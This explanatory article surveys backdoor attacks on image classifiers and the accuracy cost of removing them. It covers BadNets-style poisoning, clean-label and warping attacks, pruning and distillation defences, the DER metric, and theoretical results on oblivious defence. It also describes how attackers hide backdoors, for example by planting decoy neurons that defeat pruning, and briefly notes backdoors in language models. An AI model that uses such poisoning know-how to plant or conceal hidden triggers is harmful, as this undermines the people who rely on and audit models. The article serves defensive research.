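# The accuracy cost of removing a backdoor from a neural network

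## Backdoors, their removal and how the accuracy cost is measured

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network. A backdoored image classifier (a network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes) handles ordinary pictures about as well as a normally trained one. But when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in a picture, the network outputs a class the attacker chose, whatever the picture shows. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this in *BadNets* with handwritten digits and traffic signs. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, one of their networks classified it as a speed limit sign.

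Researchers have built many methods for removing a backdoor from a trained network. Most of these methods change the network's weights or switch off some of its neurons. The same weights and neurons may also help classify ordinary images, so the repaired network often gets more of those images wrong than it did before. This loss of accuracy is the accuracy cost, and it can range from zero to severe. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) ran one neuron-removal method on a 200-class dataset. It removed the backdoor completely, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 57.81% to 30.34%.

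### How a small patch becomes a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of 60,000 colour photographs, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each is 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, such as airplane, frog or truck. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) backdoored a network on this dataset in the classic way, by stamping a 3 by 3 checkerboard of grey and white pixels into the bottom-right corner of 10% of the training images and labelling every stamped image as class 0, airplane. They then trained a WRN-16-1 on the stamped and unstamped images together. This is a small image classifier from the WideResNet family, with 16 layers and a width multiplier of 1. The trained network classified 100% of the stamped test images as airplanes and 85.65% of the unstamped ones correctly.

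Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the average error over all the training images. If a stamped frog is labelled "airplane", its eyes, legs and green skin don't help the network predict that label. Only the patch does, because about 5,000 images have the same patch and the same label. The network could in principle memorise each of these images separately, but the patch is much easier to learn, and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the reason the attack works. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) adds that images the network currently gets wrong tend to produce larger weight updates. A mislabelled frog's features contradict its label, so it tends to produce large updates until the network has learned the patch.

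An attacker can succeed with far fewer than 5,000 images. The poisoning ratio is the share of training images that the attacker alters. Turner and colleagues reproduced the patch attack on CIFAR-10 with just 75 images, a ratio of 0.15%. The *Checkerboard* attack (2026) reached success rates of up to 95.72% with 20 images (0.04%), which kept their correct labels.

Accuracy on ordinary images holds up because the network can still learn the normal task from the untouched training images, of which there are 45,000 in the case above. A stamped frog labeled "airplane" does not contradict an unstamped frog labeled "frog", since a network can fit both by treating the patch as an exception. Gu and colleagues found signs of this exception inside their traffic-sign network, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not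 affect the other neurons in that layer. Pang and colleagues, in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022), plotted the internal activity of a backdoored network. The ordinary images formed ten clusters, one for each class, and the triggered images formed separate clusters far from them.

Inserting a backdoor sometimes lowers a network's accuracy on clean images. In the digit experiments, where the attacker relabelled one digit as another, the backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the normal network's. For traffic signs, the normal network averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean images, and networks with three different triggers averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. Gu and colleagues also found that the error rate on clean digits rose as they added more poisoned images.

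If a backdoor always sat in its own neurons, a defender who could find them could delete them without losing accuracy. Evidence from 2017 was already mixed on whether it does. The digit networks had first-layer filters that only detected the trigger, but Gu and colleagues looked for similar filters in the traffic-sign networks and found none.

### The attacks

Researchers test removal methods against a fairly stable set of attacks. Six of them come up again and again:

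- BadNets stamps one fixed, visible patch onto images and changes their labels to the target class, as in the case above.
- Blended mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, for instance random noise at 20% strength, and also changes the label; it goes back to Xinyun Chen and colleagues, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017).
- The clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues stamps only images that already belong to the target class, so that every label stays correct.
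- SIG lays faint wave-shaped stripes over images of the target class and likewise leaves the labels alone.
- WaNet warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern to it.
- The input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each image.

A clean-label attack also needs the stamped images to be hard to classify. If the attacker only stamps a patch on correctly labelled airplanes, the network can recognise the airplanes without it, so training does little to make the network rely on the patch. When Turner and colleagues tried this, the attack exceeded a 50% success rate for only one of the ten target classes, even with a quarter of the target class stamped. They therefore distorted the images slightly before stamping them, enough to make them hard for a network to classify but not enough to make the labels look wrong to a person.

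The attacks also differ in how much the attacker controls. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, classes the first four as data poisoning, where the attacker changes only the training images. With WaNet and the input-aware attack, the attacker controls the training process.

### What the defender has to work with

A company may download a trained classifier or pay someone else to train one. Testing the classifier on the company's own held-out images will not expose a backdoor, because those images do not contain the trigger. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) discuss this at some length in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*.

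In the usual repair setting, the defender has the suspect network and a clean set, which is a small set of trustworthy images with correct labels. Most experiments fix the size of the clean set at 5% of the original training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The defender does not have the rest of the training data, does not know the trigger, and in many cases does not know whether there is a backdoor. Gao and colleagues call removal "blind" when the defender repairs a network without first checking for a backdoor. Blind removal may also make a healthy network less accurate.

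A defender can use these materials in three main ways. Pruning switches off neurons or channels that look suspicious. Fine-tuning continues training the network on the clean set. Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs or internal activity of another, the teacher. Fine-tuning and distillation rely on clean images not normally setting off the backdoor, so that the network is trained on the ordinary task and not on responding to the trigger. But Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, built triggers from patterns that are common in natural images, and their backdoor kept a success rate above 96% after distillation on clean data.

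The small clean set also contributes to the accuracy cost. It is far too small to train a good classifier from scratch, and a network that trains on it for long may overfit those few images and get worse on all others. Li and colleagues describe this overfitting as a known danger of plain fine-tuning.

Some defences take the whole poisoned training set, try to filter out the poisoned images, and train a new network. Their results often appear in the same tables as those of methods that repair an existing network, so a reader comparing accuracy costs has to distinguish between the two.

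### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from four datasets. Wu and colleagues measured the accuracies below on a PreAct-ResNet18, a common 18-layer classifier, after normal training without an attack or special techniques. The last column is calculated by division.

| Dataset | What it shows | Classes | Training / test images | Normal accuracy | Clean images per class in a 5% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
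| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 93.65% | 250 |
| CIFAR-100 | Everyday things, in finer classes | 100 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 70.97% | 25 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 39,209 / 12,630 | 98.11% | about 46 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Photographs of many kinds, 64 by 64 pixels | 200 | 100,000 / 10,000 | 57.81% | 25 |

The same "5%" therefore provides far fewer images per class on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The starting accuracy also depends on the network. The backdoored WRN-16-1 networks of Li and colleagues started at between 81% and 86% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.65% in the table, so a three-point loss in their experiments affects a less accurate classifier than a three-point loss from a PreAct-ResNet18.

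### Accuracy, attack success and the cost

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free test images that the network classifies correctly.

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test images that the network puts into the attacker's target class. Turner and colleagues define it precisely. Let f be the network, T the operation that adds the trigger, x an image, y its true class and t the target class. Then

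ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ]

The condition at the end excludes images that belong to the target class, because labeling a stamped airplane "airplane" is no evidence of a backdoor. If such images counted, a perfectly accurate network with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10% on CIFAR-10, because a tenth of the test images are airplanes. Even with the condition, a network with no backdoor does not have an ASR of exactly zero, since it will mistake some other images for airplanes. At 93.65% accuracy, with the errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, its ASR would be about 0.7%. A repair that leaves an ASR of 1% is therefore not much worse than one that leaves 0.3%.

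Robust accuracy is the share of triggered images that the network puts into their true class. Attack success rate (ASR) and robust accuracy can add up to less than 100%, but not more. If a repaired network has an ASR of 5% and a robust accuracy of 80%, it puts the remaining 15% of triggered images into classes that are neither the true class nor the attacker's target. The attack fails on those images, but the network still misclassifies them.

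The accuracy cost is clean accuracy before the repair minus clean accuracy after it, in percentage points. On a test set of 10,000 images, one point is 100 images. At 93% accuracy, the sampling error of a single measurement is about a quarter of a point, so a reported cost of 0.2 points may well be due to chance.

The accuracy cost can also be negative, because it is measured against the backdoored network, whose accuracy the attack may already have lowered. Zhu and colleagues ran a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning ratio of 10%. This is 5,000 images, the size of the whole target class in the training set, so the network would have been trained on no airplane images without a trigger. Its clean accuracy was only 84.55%. Turner and colleagues had seen the same effect earlier. When they poisoned every image of the target class, the network misclassified that entire class in the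 absence of the trigger. Plain fine-tuning raised the clean accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' network to 90.38%, an accuracy cost of minus 5.83 points. The repair mostly undid damage from the attack, and the result was still about three points below what the same type of network reaches with normal training.

### Points and percent

The difference between two accuracies can be given in percentage points or as a percentage of one of them, and this causes confusion in the literature. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares its distillation method, ARGD, with NAD, an older method by Li and colleagues. In one test, the network's clean accuracy was 64.76% after NAD and 74.02% after ARGD. The difference is 9.26 percentage points, but the table lists an improvement of 14.30 because 9.26 is 14.3%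 of 64.76.

Some researchers report changes in percentage points, some in relative percent, and some use both. In their main table, Xia and colleagues give the change from the backdoored network in points and the improvement over NAD in relative percent. Li and colleagues describe their own figures as "% changes", but the figures are in points. The two conventions can give very different figures for ASR because the starting value is often close to zero. Xia and colleagues report in their abstract that ARGD reduces ASR by up to 94.85% compared with NAD, which is a drop from 2.33% to 0.12%, or 2.21 points.

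### One score for both: DER

A repair has two aims, a low ASR and a high clean accuracy, and it is tempting to fold them into one number. Zhu and colleagues proposed such a number in 2023, the defence effectiveness rate (DER), and BackdoorBench uses it too:

DER = [ max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1 ] / 2

The score treats the falls in ASR and accuracy as fractions, so a fall of 90 percentage points is 0.90. A repair scores 1 if it cuts the ASR from 100% to zero without lowering accuracy, and 0.5 if it changes neither.

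To illustrate the score, suppose a backdoored network has a clean accuracy of 93% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. Repair A lowers accuracy to 92% and ASR to 10%, while repair B lowers accuracy to 83% and ASR to 0%.

- Repair A: (0.90 − 0.01 + 1) / 2 = 0.945
- Repair B: (1.00 − 0.10 + 1) / 2 = 0.95

B scores better than A, although it loses ten points of accuracy and A loses only one, because the formula gives equal weight to a point of attack success rate (ASR) and a point of accuracy everywhere on the scale. Some users would accept that trade, but someone who runs the classifier on millions of ordinary images and rarely faces an attacker probably would not.

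DER can rate a useless network above the original backdoored one. Suppose a repair damages the CIFAR-10 network so badly that it labels every picture "frog". Clean accuracy falls to 10%, and the ASR falls to zero because the backdoor's target class was airplane. The DER is (1.00 − 0.83 + 1) / 2 = 0.585, which is higher than the score for leaving the network alone. Wu and colleagues define a companion score, the robust improvement rate, which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy. The damaged network gets about 0.14 on that score, well below the 0.5 for doing nothing, because it rarely assigns a triggered image its true class.

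High DER scores also occur alongside large losses of accuracy in real experiments. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a defence called ABL, which trains a new network from the poisoned data, cut the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 from 93.79% to zero. Clean accuracy fell from 91.82% to 80.10%, yet the DER was 0.910. On Tiny ImageNet, NAD cut the ASR of the same attack from 99.90% to 0.27% and scored 0.959. Clean accuracy fell by 7.77 points, from 56.12% to 48.35%, a loss equal to roughly one in seven of the images the network had classified correctly. Plain fine-tuning of the same network lost only 0.56 points and scored 0.995. DER sensibly ranked fine-tuning above NAD, but the scores differed by less than 0.04 despite a gap of about seven points in accuracy, because each point changes the score by only 0.005.

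The two "max" terms also prevent a rise in clean accuracy from improving a repair's score, which Zhu and colleagues justify by saying that such rises are rare. The clean-label network that gained 5.83 points from fine-tuning scores 0.946, the same as it would have scored with no gain.

Scores for different attacks are also hard to compare because ASR can't fall by more than its starting value. Zhu and colleagues tested a variant of BadNets on Tiny ImageNet that makes the network label each triggered image as the next class on the list, and the attack initially worked on only 27.81% of them. A repair that reduced this ASR to zero without lowering accuracy would have a DER of 0.639.

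## Theory: when removal must cost accuracy and when it need not

A repair can lower clean accuracy for two reasons. The network may use the same weights for the backdoor and the ordinary task, so that removing the backdoor must harm the task. Or a harmless repair may exist, but the method used doesn't find it. Experiments cannot easily determine which reason applies, because a repair that lowers accuracy does not rule out another that lowers it less. Theory can, but only under assumptions, and different assumptions lead to different answers.

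### Backdoors in spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when a backdoor can exist. They assume a task with two classes and a classifier h* that labels every input correctly. The learner chooses from a family of classifiers that includes h*. The attacker adds a patch to examples of one class, without changing their true class, and labels them as the other class. The learner then picks any classifier in the family that fits all the training examples, including the poisoned ones.

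The attack needs the family to contain a classifier that is right on ordinary inputs and wrong on patched ones. Manoj and Blum measure the family's capacity for this with a quantity they call memorisation capacity. It is the largest number k for which there are k separate sets of inputs such that, for every way of assigning one label to each set, some classifier in the family produces those labels and still agrees with h* on ordinary inputs with probability 1. They prove that, when the capacity is counted over sets of patched inputs, a backdoor is possible if it is at least 1 and impossible if it is 0.

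Suppose the inputs to a linear classifier have d coordinates but ordinary data vary in only s directions. The other d − s directions are spare, and the capacity is at least d − s. Take d = 3 and s = 2, so that every ordinary input has the form (x₁, x₂, 0), and let the true class be the sign of x₁ + x₂. The attacker's patch adds 1 to the third coordinate, and training on the poisoned data gives the weights (1, 1, 10). The ordinary input (−2, 1, 0) scores −1, which is correct. With the patch it becomes (−2, 1, 1) and scores 9, so the classifier assigns it to the wrong class. Setting the third weight to zero removes the backdoor without changing the score of any ordinary input, so accuracy does not fall.

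In this framework, a repair that loses no accuracy always exists, even for nonlinear classifiers, because h* always belongs to the family and ignores the patch. But the defender may not find it. Even in the linear example, plain fine-tuning on clean inputs would fail, because each input changes a weight in proportion to the matching coordinate, and the third coordinate of every clean input is zero. The third weight would stay at 10 unless the defender also used weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks all weights.

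Some tasks have no spare capacity. If ordinary data fill the space around the origin and the classifier must use a flat boundary through the origin, tilting that boundary even slightly misclassifies some ordinary inputs. Planting a backdoor would then reduce clean accuracy, and a perfect repair would restore it. By contrast, when d is far larger than s, Manoj and Blum show that the attacker need not know which directions are spare, because a random patch lies mostly in those directions.

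They also show that a defender who holds the poisoned training set can learn a classifier with low error on both ordinary and patched inputs if at most a third of the set is poisoned and the defender can filter out enough of the poison while keeping nearly all the clean examples. The defender must also know which patches are possible and be able to train against all of them.

### Triggers that look like ordinary features

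Removing a backdoor without losing accuracy is plausible when ordinary data never contain the trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) question whether a defender can assume this. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet, a large dataset with 1,000 classes, and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on these images were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. From the training data alone, a defender could not tell whether an attacker had added the hats or cats in this dataset just happened to wear them.

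Backdoor-like behaviour can arise without an attacker. A network trained on unaltered ImageNet will often label a picture "tennis ball" if someone pastes a small tennis ball into it. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had this effect on CIFAR-10. They conclude that no method can pick out backdoors without some assumption about the data or the attack. Existing defences assume, for instance, that the trigger is small or that poisoned images form their own cluster inside the network, and an attacker who knows the assumption can violate it.

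If a defender mistakes antlers for a trigger and trains the network to ignore them, the network may get worse at recognising deer. Deer are a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images, so clean accuracy could fall by up to ten points. The same mistake with tennis balls on ImageNet could lower accuracy by at most 0.1 points, which would be hard to notice.

The argument is weaker against a defender with a clean set. If antlers help classify the clean images, training on those images should preserve the network's use of antlers. But clean sets are small, and Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many features that matter for accuracy occur in only a few images. A feature found in one of every hundred images of a class will be missing from 25 random images of that class about 78% of the time, in which case the clean set contains no evidence that the feature is worth keeping.

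Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature is strong if adding one training image that contains it greatly changes the network's output on other images that contain it. To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each attack. They then deleted the most suspicious 10% of the training images (20% in one case) and trained a new network. Across eight attacks, robust accuracy rose to between 83% and 85%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

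Some of that loss was unnecessary. In one of the attacks only 1.5% of the images were poisoned, so at least 4,250 of the 5,000 deleted images were clean. Another method, inverse self-paced learning, assumes that poisoned images do not help the network with clean ones. Against the same attack, it reached a slightly higher robust accuracy and lost 0.5 points of clean accuracy instead of 1.6. But its assumption does not hold for every clean-label attack, and against one of these it reached a robust accuracy of only 71%, compared with 85% for the method of Khaddaj and colleagues.

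### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, get around the problem of recognising a trigger. Their defender has a suspect model with an error rate of at most ε₀, which a modest number of clean samples is enough to check. The defender's procedure must produce a new model that meets two conditions, except with negligible probability:

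- Its error rate is at most ε₁.
- It is practically the same model whichever suspect model the attacker supplied, as long as that model's error rate was at most ε₀.

Since the attacker's choice has almost no influence on the result, no backdoor can survive in it. The accuracy cost is at most ε₁ minus the suspect model's own error rate. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the attacker built the backdoor, but it does require the true labels to follow a simple pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of it for several patterns, where n is the number of input values:

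| True labels are close to | The defender obtains | Loss the guarantee permits |
|---|---|---|
| A "Fourier-heavy" yes/no function | A whole new model | Error rate grows from ε₀ to just above 4ε₀ |
| A linear function | One prediction at a time | Margin of error grows from δ/20n to δ |
| A linear function plus harmless noise | One prediction at a time | Margin of error grows from about δ/n to δ/n^(1/10) |
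| A polynomial of degree d | One prediction at a time | Margin of error grows by a factor of order (nd²)^d, with a constant inside the bracket |

The linear case is the easiest to follow. The suspect model f predicts a number, and it is accurate except on at most 1% of inputs, where the attacker may have set any value. The defender wants a safe prediction for an input x*, which may be one of the corrupted ones. So the defender never asks for f(x*), and instead works it out from other points:

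1. Pick a random point x from the whole input region and draw a line from x* through x to the region's edge. Let r be the distance from x* to x and t the length of the line.
2. Pick a second point x′ on the line, at a distance r′ drawn with probability density n(r′)^(n−1)/tⁿ.
3. Extend the straight line through the two predictions back to x*. This gives the estimate (1 − λ)f(x) + λf(x′), where λ = r/(r − r′).
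4. Drop the estimate if λ is above 4n or below −4n. Repeat many times and take the median.

Suppose the true value at x* is 10 and rises by 5 per unit of distance along the line, but the attacker has set f(x*) to 99. At distances 0.8 and 0.6, the model correctly predicts 14 and 13. Then λ = 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the estimate is −3 × 14 + 4 × 13 = 10, which is the true value, computed without using f(x*).

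The density in step 2 makes x′, taken by itself, a uniformly random point, like x. Each of the two queries therefore rarely hits a corrupted input, wherever the attacker placed x*. Goldwasser and colleagues show that at most 32% of the estimates that remain after step 4 are bad, which is too few to move the median far.

Extrapolation magnifies errors in the predictions. If the two predictions are each off by 0.01 in opposite directions, at 14.01 and 12.99, the estimate becomes 9.93 instead of 10, an error seven times as large. When λ is as large as 4n, this magnification is proportional to n. An image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 input values, so the permitted margin of error would grow by a factor of 61,440, while the share of inputs outside it would stay about the same.

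The Fourier-heavy case is closer to classification. The inputs are n yes/no values, and the true function is a weighted sum of parities. Each parity depends on whether the number of "yes" values among certain inputs is odd or even. Every nonzero weight must be at least τ in size. The defender queries the suspect model to find out which parities matter, and any sufficiently accurate model gives the same list. The defender then estimates the weights from clean samples.

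A model with 0.1% error might end up with just over 0.4%, losing about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. But the guarantee only applies if the suspect model's error rate, ε₀, is at most (τ/12)². Since τ cannot exceed 1, ε₀ must be below 0.7%. For decision trees with n inputs and depth log₂ n, τ is 2/n, so with 100 inputs the error rate can be at most 1 in 360,000.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for polynomials, a defender who must recover the true value at every point cannot avoid a large loss. On a ball of radius 1, the true function might be 0 everywhere, or it might be (1 − |x|²)^(d/2). The second function equals 1 at the centre, but in high dimensions nearly all of the ball's volume lies close to its surface, where the function is almost 0. A defender who receives a model that always outputs 0 cannot tell which function is the true one, and will be badly wrong at the centre in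 one of the two cases. This error occurs at a point the attacker chose and barely changes average accuracy.

The defender must also assume something about the task. If the labels follow no pattern, querying the suspect model helps about as much as collecting the same number of extra clean examples, and the defender might as well train from scratch.

### Flagging triggers instead

A defender could also leave the network unchanged and refuse to classify inputs that seem to contain a trigger. This would reduce accuracy only through false alarms. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as a game in which the attacker must make the backdoor work for a randomly drawn input. With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if the backdoor changes the output on a share of inputs much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension,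 a standard measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, however, no efficient detector works for the family of all reasonably small circuits, so a defence that loses almost no accuracy can exist but take too much computation to use.

That negative result assumes the attacker can write the backdoored function directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data cannot hide the trigger rule as well. If training can learn the rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. Kaneko tested this on language models. The result covers reconstructing the rule, not removing the backdoor, and in the usual repair setting the defender has no triggered examples to learn from.

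### From the theorems to image classifiers

Few bounds exist on the clean accuracy of a repaired deep network. *RePAIR* (2026) gives a simple one for networks that label the parts of an image. The share of clean predictions that a repair changes is at most the share it edits directly plus the share that changes elsewhere as a side effect. Only a changed prediction can become wrong, so this also limits the loss of accuracy. If a repair edits 2% of clean predictions and changes another 0.5% as a side effect, clean accuracy can fall by at most 2.5 points. But the defender has to measure both shares after the repair, and *RePAIR* gives no guarantee for future clean data.

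The older theorems are further from practice. Manoj and Blum assume a perfect classifier is available, but a normally trained PreAct-ResNet18 gets about 6% of CIFAR-10 test images wrong. That error rate is also far above what the Fourier-heavy guarantee allows. The linear and polynomial procedures need inputs spread evenly over a known region. A random point in the space of all 32 by 32 images looks like coloured static, and a classifier's answers on static are no use for classifying real images. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave open whether common real-world data have the structure the results require.

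A deep network also has no weight labelled as the backdoor's for a defender to delete. Ordinary images may leave many directions unused, but a neuron can still serve both clean classification and the backdoor. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) argues that this happens in a clean-label attack on spiking networks, which survived pruning that lowered clean accuracy by up to four points.

The question can also be tested experimentally, by applying the same repair to a network with no backdoor. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, did this with BadNets on CIFAR-10. For each poisoned network they trained a twin in the same way, but with at most ten poisoned images, too few for the attack to work. Seven of eight defences lowered the twin's clean accuracy, by between 0.13 points (plain fine-tuning) and 5.70 points (I-BAU, an unlearning method). The eighth, ABL, ruined the twin. With I-BAU and SAU, another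 unlearning method, the twin lost more accuracy than the poisoned network did. Much of the accuracy loss that seemed to come from removing the backdoor was therefore damage that these methods do to any network.

Fine-tuning showed the opposite pattern, lowering accuracy by 2.10 points in the poisoned networks and by only 0.13 in their twins. The difference of about two points is related to the poisoning, but Xu and colleagues do not attribute it to removing the backdoor. The poisoned networks had started 2.06 points below their twins, and a gap in starting accuracy can by itself make the same defence lower the two networks' accuracy by different amounts.

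## Pruning experiments: accuracy lost as neurons are switched off

Pruning switches off neurons one at a time, so the defender can measure clean accuracy after each removal. A researcher who knows the trigger can also measure ASR. Plotting both against the number of neurons removed gives a pruning curve. If ASR collapses well before clean accuracy does, the backdoor can be removed with little loss of accuracy. In image classifiers, the unit removed is usually a channel, the output of one filter that scans the image for a particular pattern. Researchers use "neuron", "channel" and "filter" almost interchangeably for this unit.

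### Removing the quietest neurons

Gu and colleagues had found neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, turned this observation into a repair with four steps:

1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Switch off the quietest neuron, measure clean accuracy, and go on to the next quietest.
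3. Stop when clean accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount, which in their tests was 4%.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

The experiments covered a face recogniser with a particular pair of sunglasses as the trigger, a spoken-digit recogniser with a noise pattern, and a traffic sign detector with a Post-it note. Steps 1 to 3 alone cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

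The pruning curves had three phases. The least active neurons responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changed neither clean accuracy nor the attack success rate (ASR). Pruning then removed neurons that responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and ASR fell steeply. This drop came once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, when clean accuracy was still close to its starting value. Accuracy began to fall when pruning reached neurons that clean inputs need. A defender without the trigger cannot measure ASR, and so cannot tell when it has dropped. The defender therefore keeps pruning until accuracy falls, and part of the accuracy loss comes from removing more neurons than necessary.

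Fine-tuning is meant to recover the accuracy lost to pruning. It does not reliably remove the backdoor by itself because, as in the linear example above, training on clean inputs barely changes the weights that respond only to the trigger. In the speech network, fine-tuning without pruning left the attack success rate at 43.5%.

Liu and colleagues also designed an attack against their defence. The attacker first prunes the least active neurons, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then restores the pruned neurons as decoys, with their biases lowered to keep them inactive. A defender who prunes the least active neurons removes only the decoys. In the speech network, pruning until the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% under the ordinary attack. In the face network, accuracy was already below 23% by the time the ASR dropped.

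Fine-tuning helps more against this attack. Clean inputs activate the same neurons as the trigger does, so training on clean inputs changes their weights. The full four-step method gave these results:

| Network | Attack | Clean accuracy before | After | ASR before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 97.8% | 97.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 99.0% | 98.8% | 77.0% | 2.0% |
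| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 84.9% | 87.3% | 99.1% | 28.8% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 97.4% | 97.7% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 98.8% | 98.6% | 78.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 82.0% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 36.6% |

The abstract of *Fine-Pruning* reports that the method reduced ASR to 0% in some cases with only a 0.4% drop in accuracy, but none of the six results shows a drop that large. The largest is 0.2 points, or three or four mistakes on the 1,684 test recordings, and the main text also gives 0.2 as the worst case. The traffic sign networks gained accuracy, but fine-tuning alone also raised their accuracy, to 85.7% and 87.2%, so the gain probably comes from the extra training. Their ASR is not comparable with the others because the attack on them succeeds if it causes any misclassification, rather than a particular one.

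### Searching for fragile neurons

Quietness is only a rough sign of a backdoor neuron, and an attacker can exploit it, as the decoys show. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for a different sign. They slightly changed the strength of a network's neurons, choosing the changes that most reduced its accuracy on clean images. Backdoored networks broke down sooner than normal ones, and they assigned most of the images they misclassified to the attacker's target class, even without a trigger. The changes had apparently activated the backdoor neurons.

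Their method, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), gives every neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. The defender then solves

min over m of { α · L(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b) }

Here L is the network's loss (its average error) on the clean set, w and b are its weights and biases, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's weights by that neuron's own number. The perturbations δ and ξ can each range from −ε to ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. Wu and Wang set ε to 0.4 and the trade-off coefficient α to 0.2.

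The left-hand term keeps the network accurate, and the right-hand term keeps it accurate under the worst perturbation within the budget. If a backdoor neuron is inactive on clean images, lowering its mask hardly affects the left-hand term. It does reduce the right-hand term, because the perturbation can raise the neuron's strength to 1.4 and activate it when the mask is 1, but can raise it only to 0.4 when the mask is 0. Lowering the mask of a neuron that helps to recognise frogs makes the network worse at recognising them, which increases the left-hand term. Over 2,000 training steps, the masks of backdoor neurons therefore tend towards zero. The defender prunes every neuron whose mask ends below 0.2 and returns the others to full strength, without any fine-tuning. A ResNet-18 has only 4,810 masks to learn, compared with 11 million weights, so 500 clean images were enough.

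On CIFAR-10, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1.47 percentage points over six attacks. The loss was 0.24 points for SIG and 3.53 points for BadNets, the simplest of the attacks. The attack success rate fell below 1% for five of the attacks and to 3.98% for the clean-label attack.

The perturbations matter because they put the neurons in a better order for pruning. When Wu and Wang learned the masks without them, pruning just over 5% of the neurons brought the ASR down, but accuracy began to fall sharply at about the same point because the backdoor neurons were mixed in with neurons needed for the ordinary task. With the perturbations, accuracy stayed high as pruning continued.

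They also varied the budget and the number of steps used to find the worst perturbation. The table shows the results for the Blended attack, where the network started with 94.82% accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Budget ε | Search steps | Neurons pruned | ASR after | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.19% | 93.62% | 1.20 |
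| 0.1 | 2 | 188 | 13.40% | 93.07% | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 235 | 1.06% | 92.95% | 1.87 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 0.90% | 92.72% | 2.10 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.46% | 93.44% | 1.38 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 239 | 1.30% | 94.07% | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 281 | 5.30% | 93.57% | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.34% | 94.28% | 0.54 |

With the small budget, pruning 100 more neurons lowers the ASR from 65% to 1% and accuracy by another 0.9 points. With the large budget, however, the run that pruned the most neurons lost the least accuracy, and nearly a third of the attacks still worked. Wu and Wang attribute this to the strong perturbation, which makes so many neurons look suspicious that the method can no longer pick out the right ones. Accuracy in this setting varied by about 0.4 points between repeated runs, so the smaller differences in the table mean little, but the number of neurons removed is still a poor predictor of the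 accuracy lost.

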